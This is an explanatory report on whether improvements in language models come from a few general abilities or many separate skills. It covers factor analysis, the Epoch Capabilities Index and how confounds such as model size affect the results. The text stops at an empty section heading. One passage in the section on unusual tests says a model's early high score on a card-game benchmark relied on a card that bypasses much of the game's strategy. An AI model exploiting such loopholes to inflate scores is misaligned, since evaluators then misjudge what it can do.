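# Do gains in language model ability come from a few general factors? How the claim is measured and tested

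## The claim and the accounts that compete with it

Large language models are neural networks trained to take in text and produce text. Since 2019, successive models have improved at many things at once, including school examinations, computer programming and, most recently, research mathematics. Researchers disagree about why these gains arrive together. One explanation is that a few general abilities improved, such as avoiding reasoning mistakes and correcting the ones that occur, and that this improved the specialised skills. The rival explanation is that developers improved many separate skills at the same time.

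Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the network processes enormous quantities of text, and an algorithm adjusts its numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of a word. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rewards good attempts, and training makes similar attempts more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this stage because a computer can check the answers by comparing them with a known solution or running the code. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026) that reinforcement learning began with simple tasks such as mathematics competitions, moved on to code and was then spreading to many other tasks. Recent models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call a chain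 of thought. The model can make errors in these steps, but writing them out also gives it a chance to detect them.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Two benchmarks correlate when the models that do well on one tend to do well on the other. The correlation coefficient measures this on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect agreement). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and only slightly lower, 0.68, for pairs in different categories. These figures are high partly because models released years apart rank the same way on almost any test.

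In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed this pattern in people, whose scores on diverse mental tests all correlated positively. He proposed a single hidden quantity, *g*, to explain these correlations, now known as the positive manifold. *g* is a latent variable, which means that statisticians infer it from the scores because they can't observe it directly. A general factor is a latent variable that accounts for much of the variation in scores across different tests.

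### Three claims in one sentence

"General ability rose and the specialised skills followed" contains three claims, and any of them can hold without the others.

The statistical claim is that a few numbers per model are enough to roughly reconstruct its scores on many benchmarks. This claim has good support. For example, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. But it is also the most limited of the three claims, because it describes the scores without explaining what produced them.

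The causal claim is that if somebody raised the general property in a model and changed nothing else, many skills should rise. A table of existing scores cannot settle this, however large it is, because the models in it differ all at once in size, training data, release date and their developers' priorities.

The forecasting claim is that someone who knows a model's general factors can predict its score on a specific skill, ideally one that nobody has tested yet. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this claim by giving each model a single score, fitted from many benchmarks of differing difficulty. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that converts an ECI value into an expected score. Such a forecast can be accurate even if the general factors don't cause the skill, just as a falling barometer predicts rain without causing it. A forecast can also fail when the factors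 do affect the skill. For example, making fewer reasoning errors might help a model with every open problem in mathematics, but success might still depend on whether the model has learned one obscure technique.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested the statistical and forecasting claims on the same data and found that one dimension was enough for the first but fell slightly short for the second. The data came from a public leaderboard as it stood in July 2026, with twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work or the use of software tools over many steps. On the 96 model configurations with complete scores, the rule that Zhu had fixed in advance retained just one factor. Zhu then hid each of the four work benchmarks in turn and predicted it from the other eleven. A plain average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variance in the hidden ones, and a description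 with three factors accounted for 81%.

The shortfall is small and depends on the prediction method. It appeared with linear methods, which fitted best, but reversed with methods based on decision trees. Zhu's test also predicts missing scores on one benchmark for existing models, with their scores on the other three work benchmarks still available as predictors. Forecasting a new skill in a model that hasn't been built yet is much harder.

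### A factor is not a mechanism

Psychologists have argued for a century about whether a single factor that summarises test scores shows that the test-takers have a single general ability. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies their distinction between two meanings of *g* to language models. Psychometric *g* is a regularity in test scores, and psychological *g* would be a real capacity that produces it.

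Several respectable theories accept that scores on different tests correlate but deny that a single general capacity is the cause. Godfrey Thomson's sampling theory holds that the mind has many small elements, and that any two tests correlate because they draw on some of the same ones. A similar theory holds that language models learn many small, separate skills and combine them. In the theory of mutualism, separate abilities help one another grow, as when reading builds vocabulary and vocabulary makes reading easier, so all the scores rise together. Krakauer adds a source of correlation specific to language models, their training on overlapping collections of text from the internet.

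Factors also differ from mechanisms because a factor is a property of a population of models, computed from how they differ from one another, while a mechanism is a property of a single model. For example, a researcher could measure the step error rate, the probability that a model makes a mistake in one step of a longer task, even if only one model existed. If every model on a leaderboard had the same very low step error rate, that rate might be the main reason any of them can finish a long proof, yet it would contribute nothing to the factor because it does not vary. Conversely, ten unrelated improvements that always arrive in the same release will show up as one factor.

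Still, a mechanism can produce a factor. A hypothetical model with a fatal error rate (the probability per step of a mistake that the model never repairs) of 1% would complete a ten-step task about 90% of the time and a hundred-step task about 37% of the time. Halving the rate would raise these figures to about 95% and 61%. Every task of several steps would become easier, especially the long ones, and a group of models that differed only in this rate would show a positive manifold with one dominant factor. This example assumes that the rate is the same in algebra as in contract law, and showing that this is true is a large part of establishing the causal claim.

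Researchers have proposed several candidates for the general factor. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attribute the growing length of the tasks that models complete mainly to greater reliability and to better adaptation to mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) suggests the greatest length of text over which a model can reason coherently. It also notes that the ECI moved closely with the logarithm of the time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate. This is suggestive, but it is another correlation between scores. A forum post titled *General capability* argues that the trait behind the ECI is just a propensity to score well on benchmarks, and that capability in the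 wider sense may look rather different.

### The deep world and the contingent world

Greg Burnham's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, published by Epoch AI, presents the disagreement about causes as a choice between two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well models do at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, and raising it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and work that improves one does not improve the others. Developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything.

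The history of AI has examples of both narrow and general ability. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played better than any human but could do nothing else. Early language models were trained only to predict text from the web, yet they overtook specialised systems at one language task after another.

Benchmark scores look much the same in the two worlds, and simple algebra shows why. In the deep world a model's score on a benchmark is

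*score = loading × ability + noise*

where the loading expresses how strongly that benchmark's scores depend on the general factor. In the contingent world the score depends on how much the developer spent on the skill in question:

*score = return × share × budget + noise*

Here the budget is the developer's total effort on the model, the share is the fraction of that effort that goes to this skill, and the return is the number of points gained per unit of effort. As long as developers divide their budgets in similar proportions, return times share is a constant for each benchmark. The second formula then has the same form as the first, with budget in place of ability, and a factor analysis will find one dominant factor in either case.

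In another invented example, three successive models score 20, 40 and 60 on each of three tests, in mathematics, coding and law. Perhaps their general ability rose from one unit to two to three, and each unit added 20 points to every test. Or perhaps the developer bought one, then two, then three units of training data for each subject, and each unit added 20 points to that subject's test. Either would produce the same scores. If the developer then buys a fourth unit for coding alone, the next model in the contingent world scores 80 in coding and stays at 60 in mathematics and law. In the deep world, anything that raises coding to 80 also raises the other two scores.

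Developers divide their budgets differently, so the scores should show some trace of their priorities. Burnham thinks he has found one in Epoch AI's component analysis. After the dominant dimension is removed, a weaker second one remains, and Anthropic's Claude models stand out on it. They are strong at agentic coding (programming in which the model acts over many steps with software tools), which Anthropic has made a priority, and not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Burnham counts this as a little evidence for the contingent world, but not very strong evidence. That seems right, because the second dimension is only borderline significant, and one company's emphasis on code is compatible with a large general component.

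He thinks the money that developers spend on specialised training data may be better evidence. In their interview, Patel pressed Amodei on why, if models generalise well, companies build separate practice environments to teach them Slack or a particular programming interface. Amodei replied that companies aim to produce generalisation and are not trying to cover every skill. He cited pretraining as a precedent. GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, was trained on a narrow body of literary text and generalised poorly to other kinds. Generalisation came with GPT-2, which was trained on a broad range of web text. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to produce generalisation in the same way as the range of tasks widens.

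Amodei speaks from close experience, but he also heads a company that sells these models. Even if his account of GPT-2 is right, it leaves the question partly open. Broad training improves performance on many tasks in both worlds, but in the contingent one it does so by putting more of the tasks into the training data. The worlds differ in how well models perform on tasks that the training did not cover, and spending on data doesn't measure that. A developer might buy data for every industry and find that the data for each one improves performance in all the others.

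The pace of progress depends a good deal on which account is right. If the contingent account is right, developers must invest in every gain on every benchmark, and broad improvement lasts only as long as they keep investing. Under the deep account, work on coding could also bring advances in mathematics without any extra investment.

The truth may lie between the deep and contingent worlds. *Does "generalization" generalize?*, by shash42, treats generalisation as a continuous spectrum of how far a system can extrapolate correctly from what it has seen. On that view, the two worlds are the ends of the spectrum. Theory offers little help in placing current models on it, so the evidence has to come from experiments. Turing Post quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as writing in September 2026 that "we do not have a satisfactory theory of generalization".

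### Where the accounts part ways

Burnham proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, for which developers cannot have prepared, and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. He admits two difficulties. Outsiders do not know what the training data contained, so they cannot tell what is unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which the leading models do badly also tend to attract attention, which may skew the sample.

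Epoch AI now runs two tests that come close to the proposal. *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) requires models to find the single best move in each of 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game. Epoch AI keeps the game's identity secret to prevent preparation. *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* uses an obscure, card-based board game, which models play ten times while keeping notes. Epoch AI plots each model's EBR-bench score beside the score the ECI would predict, which is the comparison the deep account requires.

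Models have improved at both. Epoch AI thinks developers probably never trained them on the mystery game. On Earthborne Rangers, early scores were well below those of an expert human, but since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, frontier models have averaged above the human median. This counts against the strictest contingent world, where models wouldn't become skilled at an obscure board game because nobody pays for that skill.

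It falls well short of establishing the deep one. Practice at similar games could carry over to a variant of a famous game. Astra's first large gain on Earthborne Rangers also involved a card that bypasses much of the game's strategy. Epoch AI has since banned the card and published a score for Astra without it.

The table lists what each account predicts. Its last row covers accounts like Thomson's, in which tasks share some components.

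| Account | Training in a single domain | An unusual new test | Mathematics in a model with no special mathematical training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep: one ability governs all tasks | Unrelated domains improve too | Scores follow the general factor | Improves as general ability rises |
| Contingent: developers pay for each ability separately | Only that domain improves | Scores stay low until developers train for it | Does not improve |
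| Overlapping components | Domains with common components improve, others do not | Scores depend on how much the test has in common with the training | Improves in part |

Some results would be less informative than the table suggests. If training in one domain doesn't improve performance even in that domain, the experiment doesn't test the deep account, which predicts gains elsewhere only when the general ability has improved. The test in the mathematics column is even harder to carry out, because it needs a model without special mathematical training. Amodei describes reinforcement learning as starting with mathematics competitions, so the leading commercial models have probably had such training, and a new theorem from one of them would be consistent with either account. A clean test needs a model whose training data the researchers know and control.

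## Extracting general factors from benchmark scores

The statistical claim is that a few numbers per model can stand in for its scores on many benchmarks. Researchers test it with methods that psychologists developed for human intelligence tests. They build a table of scores, put the scores on a comparable scale, handle missing scores, extract components, decide how many to keep, and interpret each one by the benchmarks that weigh most in it. Each step involves choices, and research groups that chose differently have reported between one and eight factors.

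### Preparing the table

Each row of the table is a model and each column is a benchmark. The rows should be distinct models, but many entries on public leaderboards are modified copies of a few base models. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, warn that these copies make results look more precise than they are and bias them towards the largest model families. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models from the website Hugging Face. They removed near-duplicates with a clustering algorithm, then models that were no longer on the site, and then any with a similar name and the same size as another, which left 591. Looser rules, which left 1,599 or 2,415 models, gave much the same results.

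A gain of ten percentage points means different things at different levels, so many analysts convert each score *p* to its logit, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). A rise from 50% to 60% adds 0.4 to the logit, and a rise from 90% to 99% adds 2.4. Analysts usually also standardise each benchmark, subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores doesn't dominate the others.

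Developers and evaluators test most models on only a few benchmarks, so many scores are missing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, fewer than one in five of the possible combinations. Researchers can avoid gaps by running every test themselves, as Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) did with 65 models and 163 tasks in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*. They can also impute missing scores, which means replacing each one with an estimate. For his component analysis at Epoch AI, Burnham estimated each missing score from the five most similar models, giving more weight to the closer ones.

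Imputation, or filling in missing scores with estimates, can make a general ability look stronger or weaker than it is. Suppose that scores in mathematics and coding correlate at 0.5 across a very large number of models, and that half of the models, picked at random, have no coding score. If an analyst fills each gap with the average coding score of the five models closest in mathematics, the correlation in the completed table rises to about 0.6. Averaging removes much of the variation in coding that is unrelated to mathematics, so the estimates follow mathematics scores more closely than real coding scores would. If the analyst instead fills every gap with the overall coding average, the correlation drops to about 0.35.

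Burnham reduced the problem by including only models with at least eight scores. His method is still biased towards finding a general component, so his estimate of its size may be somewhat high.

### Extracting components and reading them

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model, called the first principal component. The squares of the weights must add up to one, because otherwise larger weights would increase the variance. Each later component is the weighted sum with the most variance among those uncorrelated with all earlier components, and there are as many components as benchmarks.

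In an invented example, three standardised benchmarks each correlate at 0.8 with the other two. Each has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 3. Because the correlations are equal, the first principal component gives each benchmark the same weight, 1/√3, or about 0.58. The plain sum of the three scores has a variance of 3 + 6 × 0.8 = 7.8, because each of the three pairs counts twice. Multiplying each score by 1/√3 divides that variance by 3, which gives 2.6. The first component therefore accounts for 2.6/3, or 87%, of the total variance, and the other two components account for about 7% each. If the correlations were 0.5, the first component would have a variance of 2 and account for 67%.

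With *k* benchmarks that all correlate at *r*, the general formula is

*share of the first component = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k*

When the correlations differ, putting their average into the formula gives the smallest share of the variance that the first component can explain. This allows comparison of studies that report only correlations. A percentage means little by itself because it also depends on the number of benchmarks. With completely unrelated benchmarks, the first component still explains 33% of the variance if there are three and 10% if there are ten.

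A component's variance is called its eigenvalue, and analysts use eigenvalues to decide how many components to keep. Random numbers also correlate a little by chance, especially in small tables. In a table of random scores for 29 models on 27 unrelated tests, the largest eigenvalue would typically be around 3.5. The usual safeguard is parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn introduced in 1965. In a typical application, *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), a study of how AI agents differ in behaviour, simulated 500 random tables of the same size as the real one and kept a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeded the corresponding one in 95% of the simulations. If the real table contains imputed scores, a fair comparison would require deleting and refilling the same cells in the random tables.

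Burnham, at Epoch AI, analyzed benchmarks created since 2023, using each model's best score across its reasoning settings. The first component accounted for about half the variance, the second was borderline when compared with random data, and the rest looked like noise. He calls the first component general capability because all the weights he lists for it are positive and fairly similar. They range from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's advanced mathematics benchmark. The easier FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 have a weight of 0.25, close to the 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs.

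FrontierMath matters here because it tests hard mathematics, a specialised skill that general ability is supposed to have improved. Its easier tiers were about as closely related to the general component as software repair was, but Tier 4 was less closely related. Tier 4 also has a weight of −0.26 on the second component, which sets Claude models apart, while simulated office work (0.42) and operating a computer (0.35 to 0.37) have large positive weights on it.

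The low Tier 4 weight may not mean much. A benchmark can only correlate with others if models get different scores on it, and when Burnham did the analysis, Tier 4 was so hard that most models scored about the same.

### Factor analysis

Principal component analysis summarises all the variance in the scores, including variance peculiar to a single benchmark, whereas factor analysis is meant to explain only the variance that benchmarks share. It treats a score as the sum of one or more factors, each multiplied by a loading, and a remainder specific to that benchmark. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) chose factor analysis for this reason in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, arguing that one idiosyncratic benchmark with a large variance can dominate a principal component.

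Factor analysis and principal component analysis give different percentages for the same data. If one factor explains the correlation between two benchmarks, that correlation is the product of their loadings. If three benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.8, each loading must be √0.8, or about 0.89, and the factor accounts for 80% of the variance, while the first principal component accounts for 87%. With correlations of 0.5, the figures are 50% and 67%. A factor that accounts for 75% of the variance is therefore a stronger result than a component that accounts for the same share.

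When an analyst keeps more than one factor, infinitely many sets of loadings reproduce the correlations equally well. The analyst picks one by rotation, usually so that each benchmark depends mainly on a single factor. This makes the factors easier to name but tends to hide a general factor by dividing it among the narrower ones. If the analyst allows the narrower factors to correlate, the general factor reappears in the correlations between them. A bifactor model avoids the problem by giving every benchmark a loading on a general factor and some groups of benchmarks an additional loading on a narrower factor.

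### Item response models and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Item response models work with individual questions (items) instead of average scores. The common two-parameter version, as Krumdick and colleagues set it out, gives the probability that a model answers a question correctly as

*p = σ(α × (θ − δ))*

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the question's difficulty and α is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), the logistic curve, turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty the model has a 50% chance. If it is one unit higher and α is 1, the chance is 73%. The one-parameter version sets α to 1 for all questions, and multidimensional versions give each model several abilities, which each question weights differently.

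This approach estimates the difficulty of each question separately, so it can place models on the same scale even if they answered different questions. It also fits the way scores level off near 0% and 100%, which a straight line cannot do.

The ECI borrows the same curve but applies it to whole benchmarks. Ho and colleagues, most of whom work at Epoch AI, give the equation behind it in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*:

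*score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))*

Here *C_m* is the capability of model *m*, *D_b* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and *α_b* is the slope, which depends on how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. A program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them all together to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on large values. The calculation uses only existing scores, so nobody needs to estimate the missing ones.

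Suppose two benchmarks have difficulties of 140 and 160, and both have slopes of 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 should score 73% on the easier one and 27% on the harder one. If a new model scores 88% and 50%, both scores imply a capability of 160, so a single number fits both. If it had scored 88% on the easier benchmark but only 27% on the harder one, no single number would fit. The program would estimate a capability between the values the two scores imply, and the remaining errors would show that the model was relatively weak at whatever the harder benchmark tests.

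The equation does not determine the scale. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the difficulty and slope of one benchmark, WinoGrande. For the published index, Epoch AI rescales the values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. A model needs scores on at least four benchmarks to get a value, and values can shift slightly whenever Epoch AI adds data and refits the equation to all of it.

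This method assumes that models have a single ability, so unlike a component analysis, it cannot discover several. Ho and colleagues say that the assumption is false and that they made it for simplicity. The method still works fairly well. Its predictions accounted on average for 81% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. Some of the errors were systematic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, a test that involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Burnham's second component shows much the same pattern, which is unsurprising because the two analyses used essentially the same data.

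A high correlation between the ECI and a benchmark is weaker evidence than it looks, because the index is usually calculated partly from that benchmark's scores. When Epoch AI calculated these correlations, the median was 0.90 and the range was 0.46 to 0.96. The index also depends on how test questions are grouped into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its influence, even though the models have answered no new questions.

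Epoch AI now also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. The gap between the two scores roughly measures how far a specialised skill has departed from the general trend.

### What the studies found

In the earliest of the main studies, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues found three factors in the scores of 29 models, released between 2020 and 2023, on 27 tasks from HELM, a large suite of language tests. They chose the number of factors with the Hull method, which trades off how well a solution fits against how many factors it needs. Together the three factors accounted for 82% of the variance, the largest for 33% and the smallest for 17%.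 Mathematics problems and pattern puzzles loaded on a factor they called reasoning. Summarising articles and answering questions about a passage loaded on comprehension, and predicting the next piece of text loaded on language modelling.

They concluded that the abilities of language models are "not monolithic". With only 29 models, the fit was poor. The comparative fit index was 0.70, and researchers usually want at least 0.95. A Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, produced largely the same three groups of tasks.

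Even so, Burnell and colleagues' data contain a large general component. The average correlation between their tasks was 0.56, and with 27 tasks the formula above implies that a first principal component would explain at least 57% of the variance. Their three factors are also correlated, at 0.51 between reasoning and comprehension, 0.43 between comprehension and language modelling, and 0.22 between reasoning and language modelling. The study is evidence that abilities can be distinct while still being related.

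Ilić and Gignac had many more language models and a narrower set of tests. All the correlations between their twelve tests were positive, averaging 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. They had expected four groups of abilities under a general factor, as in human intelligence, but that factor model failed. Parallel analysis suggested a single factor, but a one-factor model fitted badly and a two-factor solution was unstable. They settled on a bifactor model with a general factor and a narrower one for knowledge and reading, plus three adjustments for pairs of tests that were especially alike. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. They arrived at this structure after others had failed on the same data, so it needs to be confirmed on a new set of language models.

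Part of the high average probably comes from test length. Long tests contain less random error, and on the six shortest tests the average correlation was 0.63. Similarity between the tests also contributes. Nine of the twelve came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams in school and professional subjects, and the three knowledge tests correlated at 0.98 or more.

Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" and avoid the word intelligence. Gignac and Eva Szodorai have argued that language models may show achievement, meaning expertise acquired from training, without intelligence, which would require the ability to solve truly new problems. The study of 591 models does not settle this, because a model trained on a wider range of text would do better on most of these exams whether the factor reflects achievement or intelligence.

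The strongest case for a single factor comes from *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, which reports that one factor explains 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. The researchers used factor analysis and kept only one factor based on parallel analysis. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor, which means the factor accounts for about 58% or more of each benchmark's variance and less than half is specific to the benchmark.

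The same paper also reports how ten models did on a set of puzzles adapted from human neuropsychology. The models' overall puzzle scores correlated at 0.86 with their averages on standard benchmarks, but their scores on one puzzle, which involves finding the missing picture in a three-by-three grid, correlated at only 0.09. Ten models are too few for much confidence in either number, but the low correlation suggests that a factor extracted from popular benchmarks may not extend to other kinds of tests.

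Epoch AI's correlations, with a median of 0.73 overall and 0.68 across categories, suggest that a general factor spans subjects. But the data are limited, since Epoch AI looked at 15 benchmarks and required only five models in common for each pair. Two random rankings of five models correlate at 0.7 or more about one time in eight. The median over many pairs is less affected by chance than any single correlation, but the pairs share models and so aren't independent. The categories were mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", which leaves out much of what people use language models for.

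If every pair of the 15 benchmarks correlated at 0.73, the first component would explain about 75% of the variance. Burnham found that it explained about half in a different selection of the same organisation's data.

### Why the number of factors differs

Two other studies in the table found more factors. Maimon and colleagues tested 60 models on 44 tasks, including summarising, dialogue, and legal and medical questions, and reported eight skills. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applied parallel analysis to the subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles and reasoning problems.

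| Study | Data | How they chose the number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 27 tasks | Hull method | Three correlated factors, 82% together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | Parallel analysis, then comparison of fit | General factor with 66%, plus a narrower one |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks since 2023, models with at least eight scores | Parallel analysis | One component with about half, a second borderline |
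| Maimon and colleagues | 60 models, 44 tasks | Eigenvalues above 1 and an 85% variance threshold | Eight factors |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | Parallel analysis | One factor with 75% |
| *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* | Subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard | Parallel analysis | Five factors |

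Some of the disagreement comes from the rule used to decide how many factors to keep. Kaiser's rule, which keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, tends to keep too many in small samples. In a table of random numbers with 60 rows and 44 columns, more than a dozen components would pass it. Maimon and colleagues report that their factors held up when they changed the tasks and models, but they don't claim that eight is the only correct number. The choice of rule can't explain all of the disagreement, because parallel analysis, another rule, gave one factor for the 156 models and five for BIG-Bench Hard.

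The ADeLe Team, whose own method rates models on 18 abilities defined in advance, gives two further reasons. An ability does not show up as a factor if nearly all the models have it or nearly all lack it, as with the uniform step error rate in section 1. It also does not show up if none of the tests require it. Psychologists spent decades broadening their tests for human populations, which change slowly. Language models change every few months, and researchers mostly test them on whatever benchmarks are at hand. A study therefore needs models that differ in many ways and tests that cover many kinds of task.

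The language modelling factor that Burnell and colleagues found depended partly on their choice of models and tests. Their sample included models that had gone through instruction tuning, which is extra training in following requests, and models that had not. The tuned models tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting ordinary text (−0.50), which helped to separate the reasoning and language modelling factors. If every model had gone through similar tuning, or if the tests had left out text prediction, the separation would have been much harder to see, even though the models' abilities might have been just as distinct.

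The choice of benchmarks can create the appearance of a general factor. For example, a group of models might have two unrelated abilities, mathematics and office work, and take ten tests that each depend on one of them. Suppose tests of the same ability correlate at 0.8 and tests of different abilities at zero. If the models take five tests of each kind, two components each explain 42% of the variance. If the same models take eight mathematics tests and two office tests, one component explains 66% and another 18%. If they take ten mathematics tests, a single component explains 82%.

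The ADeLe Team objects to Burnham's analysis on these grounds, saying that it used mostly reasoning and mathematics benchmarks. But his list also includes coding, games and office tasks, and the correlation of 0.68 across Epoch AI's categories is far from the zero in the invented example, so the objection probably applies more to the exact size of the general component than to its existence. The team also thinks it inconsistent to say that language models have only one to three abilities when their performance is so uneven. That goes too far, because a factor that explains 75% of the variance still leaves a quarter for other strengths and weaknesses.

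Hardy and colleagues compared six possible factor structures using the answers of more than 4,000 models to individual questions from six benchmarks. One structure treated each benchmark as a measure of a separate, unrelated ability. Another allowed these abilities to correlate but had no general factor, and a third had only a single factor. The other three combined a general factor with specific ones. A bifactor model, with one general factor and one specific factor per benchmark, performed best overall. It reproduced the correlations much better than the model with unrelated abilities, with an error of 0.05 rather than 0.09 on a standard measure of fit. A more flexible version fitted slightly better but predicted held-out answers badly, which suggests that it had fitted noise.

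However, the bifactor model predicted held-out answers only slightly better than the model with six unrelated abilities, with an average error of 0.21 compared with 0.22. A language model's other answers on the same benchmark already provide most of the information needed to predict a held-out one, so the general factor adds little. It would be useful in practice only if it helped predict performance on benchmarks that the language model hasn't been tested on.

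## Checking whether a factor reflects ability or model size, date and developer effort

Things other than ability can produce a general factor. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading scores because both increase with age. Statisticians call age a confound here. For language models, possible confounds include the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), the release date, the training data and the work developers put into popular benchmarks.

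If analysts can measure a confound, they can subtract its influence. Suppose two benchmarks correlate with each other at *r* and with the confound at *a* and *b*. The correlation that remains once the analyst holds the confound constant is the partial correlation:

*partial correlation = (r − a × b) / √((1 − a²) × (1 − b²))*

In a hypothetical example, two benchmarks each correlate at 0.8 with model size. If they correlate at 0.64 with each other, their partial correlation controlling for size is zero, and size accounts for the whole relationship. If they correlate at 0.82, the partial correlation is 0.5, so something else must also connect them.

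A partial correlation of zero between scores, controlling for model size, would not disprove general ability. Extra size might improve one general ability that raises every score, or it might improve each skill separately. If only size mattered, the partial correlation would be zero in either case. A correlation that remains after controlling for size is more informative, because it rules out size as the whole explanation.

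### Model size

Two correlations gave good reason to suspect that general factors reflect model size. The general factor that Ilić and Gignac found in 591 models correlates with parameter count at about 0.6, and the largest of Burnell and colleagues' three factors correlates with the logarithm of parameter count at 0.70. Ryan Kearns thought that such factors largely reflected size, and in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* he built what he calls the structured capabilities model to test this.

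He used the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard. The models ranged from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. For each subtask, he fitted an S-shaped curve that predicted scores from size alone. Size accounted for 12% to 52% of the variance, depending on the subtask. After he subtracted these predictions, the average correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explains part of the positive manifold, but most of it remains among models of similar size.

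The structured capabilities model goes further by putting size inside the factor analysis. Kearns kept the usual equation for the scores and added another, in which each factor (he calls them capabilities) depends on size:

*capability = weight × log(parameters) + remainder*

The remainder allows two models of the same size to differ in capability. He also transformed the scores, because they level off near the top and near the level of random guessing. Apart from some rescaling, the transformation is

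*transformed score = log((score − guess) / (1 − score))*

where *guess* is the score that random answers would earn. With four options per question, *guess* is 25%, and a score of 62.5%, halfway between guessing and perfection, becomes 0.

In the ordinary analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the subtasks share. The structured model had two factors of similar size instead. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion produced by scale. However, he also ran an analysis that used the transformed scores and left out model size, and it produced almost the same split.

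| Scores | Size included? | Shares of the largest factors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 72%, 16% |
| Transformed | No | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Transformed | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

The transformation broke up the dominant factor, while adding model size changed almost nothing. But the transformation's effect may be specific to these data. When Zhu applied a logit transformation to newer models' leaderboard scores, the first factor's share rose from 74.5% to 91.8%. Kearns's three factors also all still correlate with model size, which explains between 38% and 55% of the variance in each. And because exploratory factor analysis tends to divide a general factor among narrower ones, finding three moderate factors doesn't rule out a general one.

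The measures of fit are mixed too. Adding model size improved the two criteria that reward good fit and penalise extra parameters, but it slightly worsened the measures of fit alone.

Kearns then tested how well his capability estimates predict scores. He left out one subtask at a time and estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18. He used the lowest 80% of scores on the missing subtask to work out how they relate to those capabilities, then predicted the top 20%. This is a demanding test because it uses weaker models' results to predict those of the best models. The mean squared error, averaged over the 19 subtasks, was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an established method that uses principal components instead of factors.

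The structured model did better on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference between the averages was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from a single subtask about sequences of events. A third method, which predicted the missing scores from parameter count alone, had an error of 3.561, about three times that of the other two. A model's scores on other tasks therefore predict its score on a new one much better than its size does, which is hard to explain if the common factor is just model size.

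Parameter count is a crude measure of scale because two models of the same size can differ greatly in the amount and quality of their training text. The sample also includes many modified copies of the same base models, because Kearns removed only the 181 entries with incomplete scores. It therefore provides less independent evidence than 4,395 unrelated models would.

### Release date

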